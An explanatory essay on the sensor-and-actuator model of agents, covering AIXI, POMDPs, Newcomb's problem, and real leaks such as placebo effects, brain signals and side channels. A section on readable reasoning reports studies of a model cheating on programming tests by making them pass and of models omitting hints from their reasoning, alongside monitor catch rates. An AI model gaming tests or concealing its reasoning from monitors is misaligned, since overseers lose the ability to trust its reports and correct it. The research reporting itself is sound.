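# Agents whose thoughts affect the world directly: the sensor-and-actuator model of an agent and its failures

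## What does the standard model of an agent assume?

In philosophy, economics and artificial intelligence, a rational agent has beliefs and goals and does whatever best serves its goals, given its beliefs. The usual model of such an agent separates the mind from the world. The mind receives data about the world through sensors (eyes, cameras, a network connection) and changes the world through actuators (hands, motors, the same network connection). The mind and the world affect each other only through these channels. Philosophers and AI researchers call this model dualistic, or Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are different substances. Hardly anyone who uses the model believes this about real minds. They use it as a simplification, which works very well for a chess program.

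The dualistic picture fits people less well. Others read their faces and guess their plans, a bank can fail because its depositors expect it to, and a brain is a physical object that a drug or a blow can change. An agent that is part of the world it acts on and reasons about is an *embedded agent*, and every actual agent is one. Whether the theory of rational choice can handle embedded agents depends on which parts of the theory rely on the dualistic picture, so we need to state that picture carefully.

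### An agent that buys toilet paper

In *Agents and Environments*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) describe a program that orders toilet paper for a household. Each day it receives the online price and the number of rolls in stock, and outputs the number of rolls to order. It might order four dozen if fewer than five dozen remain and the price is below 90% of its average over the last 20 days. Otherwise, it would order one dozen if fewer than a dozen remain, or else nothing.

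A *percept* is what the agent receives through its sensors at one step. The rule, which may involve chance, is the agent's *policy*. A policy specifies both the action the agent takes and what it would do in situations that never come up. With three dozen rolls left and an ordinary price, the agent orders nothing, but its policy also specifies that it would have ordered four dozen if the price had halved.

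The program must remember prices to follow its rule. Poole and Mackworth call everything an agent has retained from earlier steps its *belief state*. They also separate the controller, which holds the belief state and issues commands, from the body, which contains the sensors and actuators. In the standard model, the "mind" is only the controller. It chooses a command, and everything between the command and the delivery belongs to the world, since an order for 12 rolls at $2.10 can fail because the shop has sold out. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* applies the same principle to animals. It places whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily outside the agent, including its muscles, skeleton and sense organs.

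### The loop of action and percept

The agent and the world take turns. In the version of Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the agent produces an action in each cycle, the environment reacts with a percept, and the next cycle begins. Write $a_t$ for the action at step $t$, $e_t$ for the percept that follows it, and $h_t$ for the history of all actions and percepts before step $t$. Two functions then describe everything. The policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each action after each history, and the environment $\nu(e_t \mid h_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each percept after each history and action. The probability of a whole history is a product in which the two alternate:

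$$P(a_1e_1\ldots a_ne_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\;\nu(e_t\mid h_t,a_t).$$

Researchers still set the problem up this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from these two functions and then criticises them, and *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) defines its agent and environment in the same way.

Planning problems often call for more detail on the world's side. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, consider a robot that navigates an office building with unreliable wheels and unreliable eyes. Their model, the partially observable Markov decision process, has a set of world states, a set of actions and a set of observations. One function, $T(s,a,s')$, gives the chance that action $a$ takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$; another, $O(s',a,o)$, gives the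 chance of observation $o$ on arrival; a third gives the reward for each action in each state. The robot never sees the state. It holds a *credence* in each possibility, which is a degree of belief from 0 to 1, and revises its credences $b$ after every step:

$$b'(s')\;\propto\;O(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

Suppose there are four squares in a row, and the third is the goal, which looks different from the rest. The robot starts with a credence of one third in each of the other three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it stays put if there is no square in that direction. It does not see the goal, so its credences in the four squares become 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so the robot now thinks it has probably been in the fourth square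 all along. Neither the transition function $T$ nor the observation function $O$ depends on the belief state $b$. The robot's beliefs change with what it sees, but they affect where it goes only through its next action.

Kaelbling and colleagues give the planner $T$ and $O$ in advance. Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, does without them. AIXI considers every computer program $q$ that could be generating its percepts, keeps those that fit the history so far, and weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer than a rival gets about a thousandth of the rival's weight. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward up to a final step $m$. In the notation that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use, where each percept consists of an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, and $U$ is a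 computer that can run any program:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Nobody can run AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes it as limit-computable, meaning that a program could produce better and better guesses at AIXI's choice but could never signal that it had finished. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) notes that computing AIXI exactly may be even harder. AIXI is of interest because it strips the model to its essentials. It assumes almost nothing about the world except that a program could produce it, but it is still dualistic.

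### The separation assumption

Let $m$ stand for the agent's beliefs, goals and policy at step $t$. All the models above share this equation:

$$P(e_t\mid h_t,a_t,m)=P(e_t\mid h_t,a_t).$$

The standard model assumes that, given the history and the current action, the next percept is independent of the agent's beliefs, goals and policy. Two households that have seen the same prices and placed the same orders face the same odds for tomorrow's price, even if their programs reason differently.

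The equation runs together two ideas that come apart in practice. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, put both into one sentence: actions are the agent's sole means of affecting its environment, and apart from them the environment contains no information about it. A further idea, about traffic in the opposite direction, completes what this report calls the *separation assumption*:

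- The *outward condition*: the agent influences the world only through its actions.
- The *information condition*: the world holds no information about the agent's mind beyond what its actions reveal.
- The *inward condition*: the world alters the mind only through percepts.

The inward condition, which needs its own equation, is that the mind's next state depends only on its present state, its action and its percept. Given these, the state of the world $w$ makes no further difference. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, concludes that nothing in a Cartesian universe can kill the agent or change how it processes information, whereas in the real universe an anvil can kill it and psychedelic mushrooms can change how it thinks. The agent can still learn under this condition. A percept can change any of its opinions about the world, but not the procedure by which it revises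 them. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as adapting its actions to what it perceives, while no event in the environment overwrites its policy.

According to the entry *Cartesian agent* in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, people most often formalise a Cartesian agent as a pair of Turing machines (idealised computers), one for the agent and one for the environment. Hutter formalises AIXI this way. The agent writes its actions on a tape that the environment reads, and the environment writes the agent's percepts on a tape that the agent reads. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, which the other cannot access.

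In *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, Ay and Löhr (2015) draw the loop as a causal diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects. The world acts on the sensors. The sensors and the old memory produce the new memory, the memory drives the actuators, and the actuators and the world's old state produce the world's new state. The outward and inward conditions both hold because no arrow runs directly from memory to world or from world to memory.

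The information condition requires a further assumption, that the world and the mind start out independent, because the arrows alone do not guarantee it. Ay and Löhr let the process begin from a joint probability distribution over world, sensors, memory and actuators, which can correlate the world with the memory from the outset. For example, a world that already contains a copy of the agent's program still has all its arrows in the right places. Wyeth and Hutter make the independence assumption explicit in their dualistic prior over possible agents and environments, where the weight of each pair is the agent's weight multiplied by the environment's. Before any interaction, learning about one therefore gives no evidence about the other.

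### How a predictor breaks the information condition

A *predictor* is anything in the world that responds to a forecast of what the agent will do or believe. Suppose the toilet-paper program comes in two versions. The eager version buys at any price when the household has nearly run out, while the patient version waits for a discount. A shop buys a list showing which version each household runs and charges the eager households more. If an eager household and a patient one have identical histories and both order nothing today, they will still see different prices tomorrow. The equation fails because the price depends on the policy even when the history and the action are the same.

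The outward condition still holds. No signal leaks out of the program while it runs, and it affects the shop only through the orders it places. The shop's list and the program's behaviour have a common cause, namely whatever determined which version the household installed.

Everitt and colleagues represent the general case with a *hidden state* $s$, a fact that the agent cannot see and that influences both its action $a$ and its percept $e$. The joint probability factors as $P(s)\,P(a\mid s)\,P(e\mid s,a)$. The action is evidence about $s$ even though it does not cause $s$, so $P(s\mid a)$ differs from $P(s)$. They call this an "information link" between action and hidden state. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has stocked a box according to the choice it expects, but they argue that the structure is common, since employers predict whether their staff are trustworthy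 and parents predict what their children are up to. When the stakes are high enough, a forecast only a little better than chance creates the same difficulty. A predictor of an AI system may be much more accurate, since it may have the source code.

The assumption still holds when the world predicts or learns from an agent's behaviour, provided it uses only the history, which the equation already includes. For example, a shop can use a household's past orders to work out when the cupboard will be empty, and an opponent can learn from the agent's earlier moves. Meulemans and colleagues show how to treat any number of other agents, with their policies, as part of a single "personal environment" for the agent under study. The shop falls outside the model when it has information about the program that the orders do not contain.

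### Where thoughts sit, and what goals may concern

None of this restricts what the agent wants, and a restriction there turns out to be necessary too. It is easiest to see in a *Cartesian world model*, which gives the mind's contents a place of their own. The model is a list of seven items,

$$(E,\;O,\;I,\;A,\;\textit{observe},\;\textit{orient},\;\textit{execute}).$$

The standard model has a set $E$ of environmental states, a set $O$ of observations, a set $I$ of the agent's internal states and a set $A$ of its actions. *Execute* maps an environmental state and an action to the next environmental state. *Observe* maps that new state and the action to an observation, and *orient* maps the observation and the agent's internal state to its next internal state. A fourth map, *decide*, maps internal states to actions and defines the agent itself. Every map except *decide* may involve chance.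 An internal state affects the environment only through *decide* and *execute*, and the environment affects an internal state only through *observe* and *orient*.

A utility function assigns a number to each way things could turn out, according to how much the agent values it. In principle it could be defined over any of the four sets. A program that counts rolls in the cupboard has utilities over $E$. Someone who wants to feel clever has utilities over $I$, and for that person a thought can be worth having or avoiding even if it never leads to an action. The separation assumption can hold fully for this person, but most of its benefits disappear, because their thoughts change how well things go by their own standard even without affecting the world. The standard model therefore also needs to assume that goals concern outcomes and that the agent's own thoughts are not among those outcomes.

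Textbooks tend to assume, without saying so, that what an agent is judged on lies outside the agent. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig insist on judging an agent by environment states and never by agent states, since an agent that judged itself could achieve perfect rationality by deluding itself. They add that humans are notorious for sour grapes, deciding after the fact that they never wanted the Nobel Prize. Reward-driven agents such as AIXI pursue a signal instead of a state of the world, but they fit the assumption too, because the signal arrives as part of the percept. Sutton and Barto count rewards as external to the agent, though they concede that an animal's body presumably computes its rewards. The assumption then holds by construction, because they have drawn the agent's boundary to leave rewards outside.

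People care about some of their own states of mind, most obviously happiness. So this condition is false of most people most of the time, and economists and AI researchers tolerate the inaccuracy.

### What the assumption buys

The first benefit is that an agent can compare actions with the world held fixed. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that ordering today costs the household 3 units of utility for certain, and that not ordering carries a 25% chance of running out, which would cost 10. Not ordering then has an expected utility of −2.5 against −3, and the agent should wait. Everitt and colleagues write the rule, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, as

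$$\arg\max_{a}\sum_{e}P_a(e)\,u(e),$$

where $P_a(e)$ is the probability of percept $e$ if the agent takes action $a$. The rule needs a number $P_a(e)$ for every action, including those that the agent will not take. Under the separation assumption the environment is a function that accepts any action, so the numbers are there to look up. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the point with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game turns button presses into pictures, Alexei can ask what any sequence of presses would lead to, and he never has to think about himself as part of the game. Once a predictor has linked his choice to the state of the game, it is no longer obvious what $P_a$ should be. One could use the probability of the outcome given the news that he chose $a$, or the probability of the outcome if something outside the game had set his choice to $a$, and these can differ.

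The model also lets an agent judge its beliefs by accuracy alone. A belief can do good or harm only through the actions it prompts, so the agent's goals need to guide only its choice of actions. The environment may change in any way, as long as the agent's beliefs affect it only through actions. Under this condition, a classic theorem restated by Meulemans and colleagues shows that if the agent's prior gives the true environment any positive weight, then whatever policy the agent follows, its predictions of the entire future converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities. The theorem covers only the future that the policy brings about, so the agent can remain wrong forever about actions it never tries.

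The positive-weight condition, called the *grain of truth*, is hard to meet when the environment contains other learners. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might follow. The best policy for one agent, given its list, may not be on the other agent's list. Adding it there changes the other agent's beliefs and therefore its best policy, which may now be missing from the first agent's list.

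Planning, finally, can start at the end and work backwards. Kaelbling and colleagues find the best action for the last step, where only the immediate reward counts, then the best action for the step before, given what the last step will be worth, and so on back to the present. The nested maxima in the AIXI formula work the same way. Say the household must have a pack by tomorrow night, and tomorrow's price will be $1 or $2 with equal chance. The agent will have to buy tomorrow at either price if it waits, so it would pay $1.50 on average and should buy today at any lower price. This calculation takes the odds of tomorrow's price as given. Suppose instead that the seller has read the agent's program and charges $2 because the agent will pay any price on the last day. A program with a different rule for the last day would have faced different odds, so the planner cannot evaluate the last step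 until the whole policy is specified.

### Fixed points

The two learners with their growing lists were looking for a pair of lists that needed no more additions. Such a pair is a *fixed point*, a value that a rule maps to itself. For example, 0 and 1 are the fixed points of squaring among the numbers from 0 to 1.

The most important fixed points here are credences. Consider an event that the agent's actions cannot affect, and a rule that maps the agent's credence in that event to the probability the event has when the agent holds that credence. A fixed point of this rule is a credence that equals the probability that results from holding it. Under the separation assumption, the rule maps every credence to the same number. For example, a credence in rain doesn't affect whether it rains, so the probability of rain might be 0.3 whatever the agent believes. On a graph with credence on the horizontal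 axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, this rule is a horizontal line at 0.3. It meets the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal, only at 0.3, so there is exactly one correct credence for the agent to find.

If credences can affect the event, the line may slope or bend, but it must still meet the diagonal if it is continuous (has no breaks), because it starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. At the left edge, the credence is 0 and the probability cannot be lower than 0. At the right edge, the credence is 1 and the probability cannot be higher than 1. The line may meet the diagonal several times, and then several different credences would each prove correct if held.

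A graph with a break in it may never meet the diagonal. Suppose the event is certain whenever the agent's credence in it is below one half, and impossible otherwise. The graph runs along the top of the square as far as the middle, then drops and continues along the bottom. It jumps over the diagonal, so no credence equals the event's chance.

L. E. J. Brouwer proved the general version of the result about unbroken lines. If a non-empty region of a finite-dimensional space is bounded, closed (it includes its own edges) and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), then every continuous rule from the region to itself has a fixed point. The possible assignments of credence to a finite list of rival hypotheses form such a region, and so do the randomised policies of an agent with finitely many situations and actions.

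Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem in 1941 to rules that return a set of values instead of a single one. Each set must be non-empty and convex. Also, if a sequence of points and a sequence of values drawn from their sets both converge, the limiting value must belong to the set at the limiting point. Under these conditions, some point belongs to its own set. In the broken example, letting the rule return every number from 0 to 1 when the credence is one half would fill the gap and make one half a fixed point. But this changes the problem, so it needs a justification. An agent choosing a policy may mix two actions in any proportion when it is indifferent between them, which is a good reason to fill the gap, but this reason doesn't apply to a world that simply switches over at one half.

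## How do real thoughts reach the world without an action?

Real beliefs can have effects that no one's actions explain. Sterrett (1999), in *How Beliefs Make a Difference*, counts a belief as a cause of something if one could change that thing by changing the belief. The most familiar effects come through intentional action, as when people buy sunscreen because they believe sunlight is harmful. Other effects depend on social and economic arrangements. People can make contracts only if some of them believe that others are trustworthy, and an object is prestigious because people think it is. Beliefs can also affect the believer's body without any intention. Someone who takes a dummy pill believing it is a stimulant may get a faster heartbeat, and someone preoccupied with how disastrous a mistake would be may make it because of that preoccupation.

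The sunscreen example fits the standard model, but the heartbeat example does not. The model treats the body as part of the world, so a belief that speeds up the heart changes the world without a command from the controller. This violates the outward condition.

Bank runs are harder to place. Sterrett grants that a run may be only the sum of many depositors' withdrawals, in which case each belief works through an ordinary action and the outward condition survives. The information condition may still fail. A depositor who reads a rumour and takes fright learns something from her own fright that the rumour did not tell her, namely how people like her respond to it. Tomorrow's queue outside the bank is then correlated with her belief, even given everything she has seen and done. (Published forecasts, which can change the outcomes they are about, raise a related problem.)

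Everyday stories about the power of belief usually mix these routes together. H. H. Price's lecture *Self-Verifying Beliefs* describes a narrow plank over a river, where people who believe they will fall in probably will. But some people who doubt they can cross never leave the bank, and staying there is a choice. Similarly, an overconfident influenza patient may choose to get out of bed too soon and relapse. Testing whether the belief itself had an effect requires holding the choices fixed.

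### Expectations and the body

Patients often improve after a dummy treatment, but many would have improved anyway, since people tend to see a doctor when their symptoms are at their worst. Sterrett, following the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, adds that a "placebo effect" in a medical trial covers every effect of factors that are incidental according to the theory behind the treatment. Such factors include attention from staff and, in sham surgery, real incisions.

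Comparing placebo patients with untreated patients separates the effect of the placebo from natural recovery. *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions* (Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2010) made this comparison using 202 trials covering 60 conditions. In the 158 trials that measured outcomes on a scale, patients on placebo did better than untreated patients by 0.23 standard deviations, which puts the average placebo patient ahead of about 59% of the untreated ones. The difference was 0.26 when patients reported the outcome themselves, but only 0.13 when an observer did. Patients knew whether they had received a treatment, and some who had may have understated their symptoms out of politeness. Part of this small effect is therefore probably a change in what patients reported, not in their symptoms.

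Expectation can have a much larger effect in the laboratory. Bingel and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Treatment Expectation on Drug Efficacy*, applied painful heat to 22 healthy volunteers connected to a drip. Their average pain rating was 66 out of 100 without any drug. It fell to 55 when the researchers secretly started an infusion of remifentanil, a strong opioid, and to 39 when they announced that the drug was starting. When they then falsely said that they had stopped the infusion, the rating rose by 25 points to 64, although the heat and the dose had not changed. This was brief pain in healthy people, so the clinical trials give a better idea of what a patient can expect.

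The secret infusion also violated the inward condition. The drug reached the brain through the blood and lowered the volunteers' pain scores by 11 points before they had seen or heard anything about it.

### Strangers who guess each other's choices

People who can read intentions in a face have access to another person's thoughts before that person acts. Economists test this ability with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, both get $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player earns a dollar more by defecting, whatever the other does. A defector also earns $2 more if the other player cooperates, so a player who plans to defect has a reason to seem friendly.

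In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had 99 students talk for 30 minutes in groups of three strangers. The students knew that a game would follow. Each then chose whether to cooperate or defect with each of the other two and predicted their moves, which gave 198 predictions. Players defected 26% of the time overall, 19% of the time when their partner expected cooperation, and 57% of the time when their partner expected defection. About 76% of the predictions were right, compared with about 65% expected from random guesses in the same proportions.

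*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three further studies and pools them with the original and two earlier replications, for a total of 1,368 predictions. It measures skill by an odds ratio, which is the odds that a guesser predicts cooperation when facing a cooperator, divided by the same odds when facing a defector. A guesser without skill scores 1. The pooled figure was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. At that ratio, a guesser who predicts cooperation from 80% of cooperators also predicts it from about 65% of defectors. The results varied between studies by more than chance would explain. One of the new studies showed no skill (0.90), while another showed a large effect (4.00).

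People guessed their partners' moves no better than chance when the game came as a surprise. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, let 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes and only then told them about the game. The students correctly guessed 109 of the 206 moves made towards them, where chance would give 108.1. They had already chosen their own moves, and 87% of their guesses matched their own move towards that partner. They seem to have assumed that others would treat them as they had treated others. Separate groups who watched the conversations on video hardly did better. Viewers who learned of the game only afterwards got 228 of 409 guesses right, where chance would give about 210, and those who knew beforehand got 213 of 411, where chance would give about 207.

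Manson and colleagues point out that players who know the game is coming can talk about it and make promises, so the task becomes detecting lies. This matters for the separation assumption because a promise is an action. A guesser who only weighs what people say is using the history, which the standard model allows. A guesser has found a leak only if they pick up something the speaker did not choose to send, such as a fleeting expression. The experiments with an announced game don't separate these sources cleanly. Sparks and colleagues left out players who had said they would defect, since their partners had all guessed correctly, but the other players' promises remained.

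Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, removed the conversation. They filmed players for a few seconds just before their choices in a repeated version of the game. Raters around the world then saw the video, a still photograph, a label giving the player's gender, or only an identification number. Raters who saw a video, a photograph or a label beat chance, but the video was no better than the photograph, and the photograph was no better than the label. A gender label only places the player in a group whose average behaviour the rater may know something about, so these raters' success suggests that the information condition fails while the outward condition holds. Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024) also tested photographs and state their conclusion in their title, *The role of facial cues in signalling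 cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*.

Deception can even reverse the signal. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, participants more often turned down people who intended to cooperate than people who intended to defect. Defectors might have worked harder to hide their intentions because defecting had the higher payoff.

A *translucent agent* is one whose intentions others can detect with some probability, but not with certainty. On this evidence, people are only slightly translucent to strangers, and mainly when both sides know what is at stake. Experiments on cooperation between translucent players test how people behave when they know that others may detect their intentions.

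### A computer that reads the brain

Electrodes on the scalp can detect a slow negative electrical signal, the *readiness potential*, that builds up before a voluntary movement, mainly over a brain region called the supplementary motor area. *The Compass of Commitment* (2025) describes the signal as starting before the person consciously decides to move.

*Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a game that Schultze-Kraft and colleagues built around this signal in 2016. After a green light, participants waited about two seconds and then pressed a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light came on. At first the red light came on at random. The researchers used brain recordings from this stage to train a program to recognise an approaching press, and then let the program control the light.

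The program's predictions were imperfect, and it had little time to use them. According to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, participants could cancel a movement if the red light appeared more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun, but with less warning they moved anyway. *Probing for Intentions* cites an estimate from another method that places this point of no return at about 130 milliseconds.

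Whenever a participant cancelled in time, the light had come on in response to preparations for a movement that never happened. The participant's brain had changed the world without any action, so this is a very clear failure of the outward condition.

The readiness potential is hard to count as an action, even if preparing to move is something people do, because people don't seem able to control it. In a follow-up experiment, *Suppress Me if You Can*, Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues (2021) showed participants the size of their readiness potential after each movement and asked them to make it as small as possible. The researchers found no evidence that anyone could.

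Brain scans can also give some information about *what* a person will choose before they decide. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon and colleagues (2008) scanned people who were free to press a left or a right button. Brain activity several seconds before the decision predicted the choice about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

### Drivers who know a car's policy

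A reader who knows the agent's policy does not need access to its brain. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that wants to know whether its self-driving cars should drive carefully. Each day the car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random. Other drivers cannot tell which it has picked, so they behave the same way around it in either case. The experiment will therefore probably favour careful driving, because it prevents accidents and takes only a little longer.

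Then the company puts thousands of careful cars on the road. Other drivers learn from the news, or from meeting cars of the same type, that these cars rarely take risks, so they cut in front of them and refuse them right of way. Journeys take longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Bell and colleagues cite reports from 2016 and 2020 that human drivers do bully cautious self-driving cars, but they don't estimate how much time the cars lose. In 2016 the carmaker Volvo planned to leave its self-driving test cars in London unmarked, so that other drivers would not recognise them and take advantage.

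In a *policy-dependent environment*, outcomes depend on the agent's policy as well as on the action it takes. Whether the road is one depends on what we count as the agent. If the agent is a single car on its first day on the road, other drivers already know how it will respond when they cut in, so the information condition fails. If the agent is the whole fleet, drivers have learned this from its past behaviour, which is part of its history, so the standard model still works. Even then, an experiment that randomises over days gives the wrong answer, because a day is too short for other drivers to find out what changed.

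Someone who would like to watch a cat video may decide against it because they know the site will then recommend little else. The viewer is responding to the recommendation system's policy, so whether any one recommendation succeeds depends on what viewers think the system will do next.

### What a computation gives away

Computers leak their thoughts more reliably than people do. Suppose a program checks a password one letter at a time and answers "no" at the first wrong letter. Every wrong guess gets the same answer, but the answer takes slightly longer to arrive when the guess begins correctly. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters, but anyone who can time the rejections precisely needs at most 208 guesses, 26 for each position.

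*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed that the running time of common encryption methods can reveal the secret key. In *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Kocher, Jaffe and Jun recovered keys by measuring the power that smart cards consume, which varies with the operations a chip performs and the data it processes. Both leaks break the outward condition, because a computation takes time and power, and these affect the world whether or not the program outputs anything.

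Language models also have leaks of this kind. A chatbot usually sends its answer in small encrypted pieces as it writes. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of these pieces for 28 models. For many of the models, the classifiers could identify conversations on a chosen topic almost perfectly without decrypting them.

The outside world can also affect a circuit through its physical hardware. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. The program tried different connections between transistors on a real circuit board and kept the arrangements that scored best. Some of the circuits it kept worked as radio receivers. Instead of generating their own signal, they picked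 up and amplified signals from nearby computers, using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial.

The designers had given the circuit no radio sensor, so the inward condition failed for the inputs they had listed. Adding the aerial to the list of sensors restores the condition, but this works only for channels that someone has already discovered. The evolutionary program produced a circuit that used this channel before anyone knew about it.

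### Thinking in readable text

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The model computes each new word from all the words so far, so the written reasoning serves as its memory while it works on a problem. This reasoning is ordinary text, so a person or another program can read part of the model's working memory, unlike the private work tape that each machine had in the two-machine picture of AIXI.

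Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps an observer. They studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model, acting as monitor, caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the first model's actions and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

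But the text is an incomplete record. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Using a hint to change one answer takes little reasoning, but a plan with many steps is harder to carry out without writing some of it down. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), models were easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length, which fits this explanation.

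Whether readable reasoning violates the separation assumption depends on whether the reasoning counts as thought or action. If it counts as thought, the outward condition fails, because a monitor can stop the model over a plan it has not yet acted on. If every written word counts as an action, the condition holds for the text, but the agent may face consequences for considering a bad option, even if it then rejects it. In the standard model, an agent can consider and reject a bad option without consequences.

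### Which effects are large enough to alter a decision?

An effect can be real and still too small to matter. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, suppose your partner will cooperate only if they expect you to. Defecting earns you an extra dollar, and your partner's cooperation is worth two dollars to you, so cooperating pays only if it makes your partner at least 50 percentage points more likely to expect it. A reader with the pooled odds ratio of 2.19 would be at most 19 points more likely to expect it, which is worth 39 cents to you. Even for the students in the original experiment, the difference was only about 29 points, or 59 cents. For most people dealing with strangers, then, being readable is a reason to cooperate only if the other side's trust is worth at least five times what they would gain by cheating.

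Other leaks have already changed how people design software and medical trials. Programmers write encryption software so that its running time does not depend on the key, and medical researchers do not tell patients or doctors who is receiving the placebo. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* advises against letting a predicted movement trigger anything critical, since the person would lose the chance to reconsider.

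| Case | Condition it breaks | Size of the effect | Large enough to alter a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | Information | Not measured here | Yes, if a depositor's own alarm is good evidence of other people's |
| Placebo | Outward | 0.23 standard deviations in trials; up to 25 points out of 100 in the laboratory | Yes for how to run a trial; sometimes for a patient in pain |
| Secretly infused painkiller | Inward | 11 points out of 100 | Yes |
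| Strangers guessing choices | Outward or information | Pooled odds ratio 2.19; no better than chance in an unannounced game | Only when trust is worth far more than cheating |
| Brain signals before a movement | Outward | Useful until about 200 milliseconds before the movement | Only in split-second contests |
| Cautious self-driving cars | Information, for a single car | Reported but not measured | Yes: Volvo planned to leave its test cars unmarked |
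| Running time and power use | Outward | Can reveal an entire secret key | Yes |
| Evolved radio | Inward | The outside signal replaced the intended function | Yes, for anyone relying on the circuit |
| Readable reasoning | Outward, if the text counts as thought | 95% of cheating caught, against 60% from actions alone | Yes |

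## What should an agent do when its choice has been predicted?

Strangers can read each other only slightly, so most people lose little by acting as if they can't be read. But in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick brought to wide attention in 1969, the predictor is very good and a great deal of money depends on its prediction.

An agent has two boxes in front of it. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor guessed which it would do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. The agent knows all of this.

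Let $a$ be the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that its guess is right, whichever choice the agent makes. The expected winnings, conditional on each choice, are

$$E[\text{one box}]=1{,}000{,}000\,a,\qquad E[\text{both}]=1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000\,(1-a).$$

The first is larger whenever $a$ exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. With a 99% accurate predictor, the two expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000.

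The argument for taking both boxes is just as simple. Taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. Either way, the agent is $1,000 better off with both boxes, however accurate the predictor. Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was, and that each half thought the other was being silly (quoted in *Newcomb's Problem*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

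### The missing probability

Savage's rule needs a probability $P_a(e)$ for each outcome $e$ under each action $a$, but when a hidden state influences both the action and the outcome, it is unclear which probability to use. In Newcomb's problem, we can think of the hidden state $s$ as whatever the predictor detected in the agent, which makes the agent likely to choose one way and also determines what went into the box. The problem description specifies how likely each hidden state is, how likely each action is in that state, and what the agent gets, but not whether the agent should treat its own action as evidence about $s$. Everitt and colleagues conclude that we cannot state the problem in Savage's framework without first deciding this, and they set out the two standard answers.

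Under *evidential decision theory*, the agent treats the action as evidence. It chooses

$$\arg\max_a\sum_e P(e\mid a)\,u(e),\qquad P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a).$$

Under *causal decision theory*, the agent asks what would happen if something outside the system set its action to $a$, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as $do(a)$. The calculation drops the factor $P(a\mid s)$, through which the hidden state influences the action, and leaves everything else alone:

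$$\arg\max_a\sum_e P(e\mid do(a))\,u(e),\qquad P(e\mid do(a))=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s).$$

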